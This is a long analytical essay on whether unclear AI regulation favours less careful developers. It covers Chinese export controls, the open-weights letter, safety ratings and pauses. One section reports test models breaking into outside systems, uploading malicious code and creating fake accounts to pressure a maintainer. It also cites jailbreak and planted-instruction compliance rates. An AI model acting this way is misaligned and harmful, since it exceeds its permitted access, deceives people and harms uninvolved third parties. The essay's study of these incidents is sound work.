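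On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Companies may not export technologies that the list prohibits, and they need a licence to export those it restricts. Prohibited technologies would include AI for generating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data would also be prohibited. AI tools that help find software flaws would be restricted.

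The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how the model reaches people abroad. The table follows the commerce ministry's explanation, which 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported in the Xinhua article *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
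| As an open-source release | Licence, close to automatic |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be close to automatic |
| Installed on other servers abroad | Ordinary export licence |

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be outside the controls altogether.

Under these rules, a developer could publish its weights worldwide more easily than it could install the same model on one foreign bank's servers. Selling access online would be easier still, because it would need no licence. The exclusion for public technology also rewards anyone who publishes before the list becomes final. But the exclusion may protect less than it seems to, because published weights do not reveal how the developer trained the model, and the ministries could still control the training methods.

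The scope of the rules is also partly unclear. A general model that writes good code can usually find security flaws and may be able to write malicious code. Its developer has to work out whether that makes the model restricted, prohibited or neither, and a quick licence is no use if the model is prohibited.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), asks who is sending and receiving the technology, what it is for and how much the export is worth. Its announcement mentions transfers of ownership and licences for use abroad, but does not name open-source releases as a separate case. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered anyway within about a week. 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covered open release and overseas licensing of recent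 and forthcoming models.

Officials presented the draft as a way to make policy more predictable. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies could carry on commercialising "as usual". But in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off its open models, even though it was not doing so. The commerce ministry has promised to keep adjusting the list, so a developer planning next year's model cannot count on an automatic licence.

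### The open-weights letter

American developers also worried about restrictions in July 2026, as the Trump administration debated how to respond to Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The State of AI lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face among them. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed over the following weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only major American laboratory that had not signed.

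The letter's signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open weights help safety, because outside researchers can find a model's faults and people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would "drive innovation overseas", which is a warning about strict rules rather than unclear ones.

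Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives that loss of control more weight. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because their developers cannot update or withdraw them. Nvidia replied that people can misuse any powerful technology and that defenders need AI they can run themselves.

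OpenAI's hacking incident that month supports parts of both arguments. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, security restrictions on commercial closed models blocked the work, so Hugging Face used open models on its own computers. OpenAI had not published the weights of the attacking models, so keeping a model closed had not contained it. But OpenAI could shut those models down, which it could not have done with copies on other people's machines.

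Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses Anthropic of inconsistency because the company had made much the same argument as the letter when the government shut off Fable 5 in June. But one important difference is that Anthropic was defending a model it could still correct, as it did before bringing Fable 5 back.

Commercial interests explain many of the positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft sells cloud computing. DoorDash, another signatory, saves money by using open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to list its shares. But OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, and it signed the letter, as did Google. They gave up little by signing, since the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model. Meta, for example, signed three months after releasing Muse Spark without its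 weights.

### Publishing before a ban or holding back

If developers publish early because they fear a ban, releases should come sooner than planned when restrictions seem likely. Two Chinese releases in autumn 2026 offer some support for this. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights were public by 22 October, less than a week after the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot published the Kimi weights before the consultation closed on 15 November.

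However, both companies regularly publish weights, and neither is known to have brought a release forward. Zhipu had already published GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot waited 12 days between launching Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, which would be odd if it were trying to publish before a ban. The draft also gave them little reason to hurry, since open releases would get a licence almost automatically.

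The evidence that unclear rules make developers hold back is a little more direct. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), the founder of a start-up selling AI to businesses abroad said that, before the draft, smaller companies had to guess where the legal limits were, and many had been conservative abroad to avoid risk. The founder expected more developers of open models to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax in registering. But this is one anonymous source, who was talking about foreign business in general, not about a decision to withhold weights. The draft also reassured companies that the rules for open releases would be mild, so any new confidence may come as much from leniency as from clarity.

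Among the four larger developers, commercial position predicts release decisions better than either theory. Alibaba and OpenAI publish models that attract developers but sell access to their best ones. Meta published its best models while it had little to sell, and stopped when that changed. Moonshot, a smaller company, is trying to win users from richer competitors, and an open model is a cheap way to reach those users. These choices make sense without any legal uncertainty, and several came before the uncertainty that might have explained them.

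Uncertainty could still change the timing or terms of a release. The best example is Meta's licence for Llama 4, which excludes only European developers, because a commercial motive alone does not explain that exclusion. Unclear law led Meta to restrict who could use the weights, but Meta still released them.

Wrongly withholding a model's weights is much easier to reverse than wrongly publishing them. A developer that waits will lose some users, but it can still release the weights once the law is clear. If a developer publishes a dangerous model because it fears a ban, copies will remain after the ban takes effect. Even if most developers respond to unclear rules by waiting, one that publishes could do lasting damage, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

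## What the cases share and whether legal caution goes with safety

Whether regulatory uncertainty favours less careful developers depends largely on ρ in the earlier formula, the correlation between legal caution and safety culture. Nobody has measured ρ, and the best evidence about it comes from safety ratings and from how a few companies have responded to the law.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July, grades nine companies. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The 37 indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, written safety policies, whistleblower protection and results on safety benchmarks.

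No company did better than a C+. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got 1.32, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and Alibaba got a little under 0.9 each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute acknowledges that these grades depend on what companies choose to disclose, which makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it cannot check most of what they report. It also concedes that relying on documents may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", the trait that matters most here. The closest indicator is whether employees feel able to report safety concerns. The experts found that several companies' records on this were worse than their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

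The index also gives companies credit for cooperating with the institute, by answering its survey and by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. Signing the EU's Code of Practice earns credit too, so using the grades to test whether signatories are more careful is partly circular. But all three indicators are in the same one of the six areas, and leaving that area out would hardly change the order of the companies.

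The lower rankings are unstable. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth. In the next edition, seven months later, xAI was seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger and appears in both editions.

### A rating of written promises

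*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scored only the safety policies of 12 companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI scored no Chinese companies, and Mistral had not published the policy it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

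The two ratings agree about Anthropic and OpenAI, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for part of its index. SaferAI also assumes that companies will keep their promises. It notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, although xAI's policy promised to share test results.

Legal caution can distort such scores in either direction. SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will", but SB 53 gives companies a legal reason to prefer the vaguer wording. A company that is careful about both law and safety may therefore score worse than it deserves.

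Other companies may publish safety work partly for legal reasons. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that evaluations and voluntary commitments can steer regulators away from binding rules and toward standards that the industry controls. They do not claim that the safety techniques are ineffective. But if they are right, a company with a shrewd legal strategy can earn a better safety rating than its culture deserves, and the ratings will make legal caution and safety look more closely related than they are.

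### Official tests of Chinese models

Government tests avoid some of these problems because they examine models rather than documents. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

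The centre is not neutral. When the Trump administration renamed it, the centre took on the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with DeepSeek's failing grade.

DeepSeek does not represent every Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Alibaba and Zhipu a C− for current harms, which includes safety benchmark results. Meta got a D−, partly because of its record on children's safety. The two Chinese companies did worst in areas where grades depend on published tests and policies. The institute gave its experts background on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but this could not make up for missing documents.

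### Safety grades and legal conduct

The table lists eight developers' July 2026 grades and what each has done about the law. The fourth column includes delays that were probably due to legal concerns.

| Developer | Safety grade | EU Code of Practice | Products withheld or delayed for legal reasons | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed | Claude web app reached the EU 71 days late in 2024 | Closed |
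| OpenAI | C | Signed | ChatGPT's advanced voice mode reached the EU about four weeks late | Best models closed, some smaller ones open |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed by Google | Bard chatbot reached the EU almost four months late in 2023 | Best models closed, some smaller ones open |
| Meta | D+ | Refused | Multimodal Llama models withheld from EU developers | Llama open, best model closed since April 2026 |
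| Alibaba | D− | Not signed | None known | Best model closed, many smaller ones open |
| xAI | F | Safety chapter only | No clear case | Best models closed, some older ones open |
| DeepSeek | F | Not signed | None by choice. Italy ordered it to stop processing Italians' data | Open |
| Mistral | F | Signed | None known | Mixed |

The three companies with the best grades all signed the Code and have delayed products for legal reasons, which suggests that ρ is positive. But Mistral signed the whole Code and came last in the index. As a French company, it had good reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, although it had lobbied for lighter rules. Kraus recalls that its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, warned in 2023 that high compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

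*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers' transparency on 100 indicators, found a similarly weak relationship. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other developers, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as how people may use their models. Mistral again finished near the bottom, while DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI.

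Meta breaks the pattern in the opposite way. GovAI found that Meta delayed or withheld a larger share of its European releases than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google did, yet its safety grade is lower than theirs. Past penalties may explain its caution better than a concern for safety. In 2023 it was fined about $1.3 billion, the largest fine yet under the GDPR, and it earns a great deal from advertising in Europe. It therefore has reason to be careful with Europeans' data, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risks from AI.

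Anthropic has the best safety grade but has not always been legally cautious. It downloaded pirated books and, by one disputed account, refused the government's request to hold back Claude Fable 5. OpenAI, which has a lower grade, accepted a similar request.

Legal caution therefore seems to vary from one area of law to another, even within a company. Meta was cautious about data protection but rejected the Code. Anthropic signed the Code but took risks with copyright. ρ may therefore have one value for data protection law and another for laws about dangerous models. The second value matters more to the claim, but there have been few chances to observe it.

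### How little eight companies can show

The four companies in the table that signed the whole Code rank first, second, third and eighth for safety. This could easily be a coincidence, because four companies picked at random would rank at least that well overall about 17% of the time.

A better measure of legal caution would not solve the problem. Suppose researchers scored all eight companies on it and found a correlation of 0.5 with their safety grades. With so few companies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the researchers could not be sure that ρ was positive. They would need a correlation of about 0.7 to rule out zero at the same confidence level.

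Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because the companies are not independent examples. Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same government, and the leading American labs have hired many of one another's staff.

These eight companies are most of the frontier, so there is arguably no larger population to learn about. In that case, a general correlation matters less than which companies hold back and which take their place.

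### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from each of the four companies with the highest safety grades (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) broke into outside organisations' systems while their developers were testing them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

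In a separate July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

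CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

The developers with known break-ins have higher safety ratings than those without, so break-ins don't measure carelessness. A company can have this kind of accident only if it has a capable model and tests the model's hacking abilities hard, so a developer that doesn't look for such failures will have few to report. The public hears about an accident only if the company, a victim or a journalist reports it. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment because they had published almost nothing to assess.

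The incidents still count against the highly rated companies. Keeping a model with hacking abilities off the internet is a basic precaution, and several of them failed to take it. Nothing in their published policies would have warned outsiders, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies rarely disclose enough about their security for it to judge. Anthropic's detailed account is evidence that it is willing to report mistakes, which is part of a good safety culture, but the mistakes are evidence of weaknesses in another part of that culture.

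### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

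Tegmark is the president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not careful enough. The index gave Anthropic only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Several of the experts described both Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

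Accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and presumably had other complaints about Anthropic, also signed the statement. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many people think Anthropic's safety practices are worse than other companies'.

Anthropic defends its position as a bet. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, it reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This argument relies on much the same assumption as the claim about regulatory uncertainty, that less careful companies will take any ground a careful one gives up.

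### Does a pause hand the lead to others?

Anthropic used that assumption to justify a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models, whatever its competitors did. The new version commits it only to considering a pause, and makes the decision depend partly on competitors.

The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the experts behind the index blamed Anthropic in particular, writing that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

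The experts' main objection is that if companies' policies let them relax their rules when competitors do, all the policies can weaken together. Each company can justify the change by pointing to the others, even if all of them would have preferred to keep the stricter rule. The old promises may not have been very reliable either. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst at protecting model weights.

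By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the option of a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that their support was heavily conditional. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals did not settle what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Anthropic then delayed work on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

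This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Anthropic's argument. If any pause by a careful company let worse ones take over the frontier, a six-week delay would be a mistake. Anthropic apparently thinks a short pause is acceptable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That supports Anthropic's view that one company's pause gives the world little extra time, but it doesn't show that careless developers will gain from the pause.

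OpenAI also announced a two-week halt to some training in August, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet. It still launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November and remained among the leaders. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which would be a much harder test of whether a developer can pause without falling behind.

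A pause mostly benefits the closest remaining competitors. If Anthropic stops alone, OpenAI and Google are best placed to benefit, and they have the second and third highest safety grades. If all three stopped and nobody else did, the frontier would pass to companies that average about 0.75 points in the index, or a D−. Losing the frontier to careless developers is therefore a much more plausible risk when the careful ones pause together. Unclear American law could lead all three to pause, because they are all American companies, but so far they have kept developing models despite it.

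### The cases side by side

The table applies the four questions to all the cases.

| Case | What was unclear? | Who moved, and who gained? | Were those who gained less careful? | Uncertainty or strictness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto exchanges | Which tokens were securities, and how to register | FTX and Binance moved between foreign bases and gained customers | Yes | Mostly strictness. The worst conduct broke clear laws |
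| Recombinant DNA | What a town might demand | Biogen and Genetics Institute settled in Cambridge, which gained an industry | No good evidence | Both. Uncertainty favoured the town that had rules |
| Stem-cell clinics | Whether a patient's processed cells were a drug | Clinics stayed put and gained patients | Probably | Mostly costly approval and weak enforcement |
| GDPR | What counted as consent or a legitimate interest | Few moved. Google and Facebook gained market share | No general sign, but X and Clearview fit | Mostly compliance costs. Uncertainty affected foreign investors and Meta |
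| Copyright and training | Whether training was legal, and whether weights could be infringing copies | Stability trained in the United States. No leading developer is known to have moved | No evidence | Strictness in Britain |
| Chip controls | When the government would restrict remote access | Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used chips abroad | Than American laboratories, probably. Than Chinese rivals, no evidence | Strictness. A clear ban had a well-understood gap |
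| EU and Californian AI law | How to meet the standards, and how far the research exemption reached | Meta withheld models and others delayed some. No laboratory left | Little sign | Both caused delays in the EU |
| Order against Anthropic | Whether and why the government would act again | Customers had to use other models, mostly for 18 days | Chinese open weights had weaker safeguards, but few customers clearly switched because of the order | A ban at first, uncertainty afterwards |
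| Open or closed release | Which rules would apply to published weights | Meta excluded European developers from Llama 4 | No evidence | Mostly neither. Commercial motives explain more |

The stem-cell clinics come closest to fitting the claim, because careless sellers multiplied while careful developers were still running clinical trials. Crypto fits it partly. In both cases, the businesses that gained had broken or ignored rules they probably understood, so uncertainty at most contributed to their gains. Five differences help explain why these two cases went worse than the rest.

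### Cost of entry

Stem-cell clinics cost little to start. When entry is that cheap, there are many possible entrants, and a few are likely to be very bold or very careless.

Frontier AI does not meet this condition, because few companies can afford to train a leading model and those that can have a lot to lose. People who strip the safeguards from published models do meet it, so that part of the field looks more like the clinics.

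### Reach of the law and strength of enforcement

Bold companies did well where they could serve customers, or use people's data, from places the authorities could not easily reach. Clearview kept a database of European faces without an office in the EU. The FDA could reach the clinics but seldom acted against them. By contrast, Somerville could refuse Genetics Institute a permit, and the Irish regulator stopped X from using Europeans' posts within weeks of learning about the practice.

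Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. The US government can readily act against American companies that run closed models, as Anthropic's experience on 12 June showed. The EU can fine any developer that sells there, although it has not yet done so under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Neither can do much about copies of a Chinese open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

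This unevenness could produce a selection effect even if ρ were zero. The companies that governments can reach most easily include the three with the best safety grades, while those harder to reach mostly have worse grades. Enforcement that falls mainly on the first group could shift business toward the second, regardless of how cautious any company is about the law. American chip controls counter this shift by slowing Chinese developers.

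### How long the doubt lasted

Meta paused its use of Europeans' posts for less than a year. Clinics had well over a decade to grow while courts and officials argued about their treatments. Crypto exchanges had about eight years between the SEC's first report on tokens and its change of policy. The longer legal uncertainty lasts, the more time bold companies have to build a lead, and the less likely cautious ones are to catch up after waiting.

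Frontier AI probably meets this condition. Governments have been changing direction since at least 2023, when France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models, after earlier proposing that the AI Act cover them. By the summer of 2025, as Kraus describes, the European Commission had withdrawn a directive on AI liability, Britain was still delaying its own law, and Congress had considered blocking most state AI laws without replacing them. Much was still unsettled at the end of 2026, three years after France's reversal, which is a long time in a field where companies replace their best models every few months.

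However, prolonged regulatory uncertainty can change which companies lead only if cautious companies wait. The leading laboratories have mostly delayed products for weeks or months in particular places, while continuing to train new models.

### Whether customers can see quality

When buyers cannot tell a careful seller from a careless one, the careful seller gets no reward for the extra expense of being careful. FTX's customers could not see that it was spending their money, and a licence made the company look respectable. Stem-cell patients had little way to judge a clinic's claims.

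A company buying AI can check whether a model writes working code or answers its customers correctly, but it can't check how well the developer protects the weights or whether the model would behave differently outside a test. Safety ratings help only a little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

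Even perfect information might not change which AI models customers buy. FTX's customers lost their own money, so they would have left if they had known. But if someone uses a frontier model to attack a bank, most of the harm falls on people who never chose the model. Airbnb and DoorDash had sensible reasons to pick cheap models for routine work, and neither would suffer much of the harm if a criminal used the same weights elsewhere.
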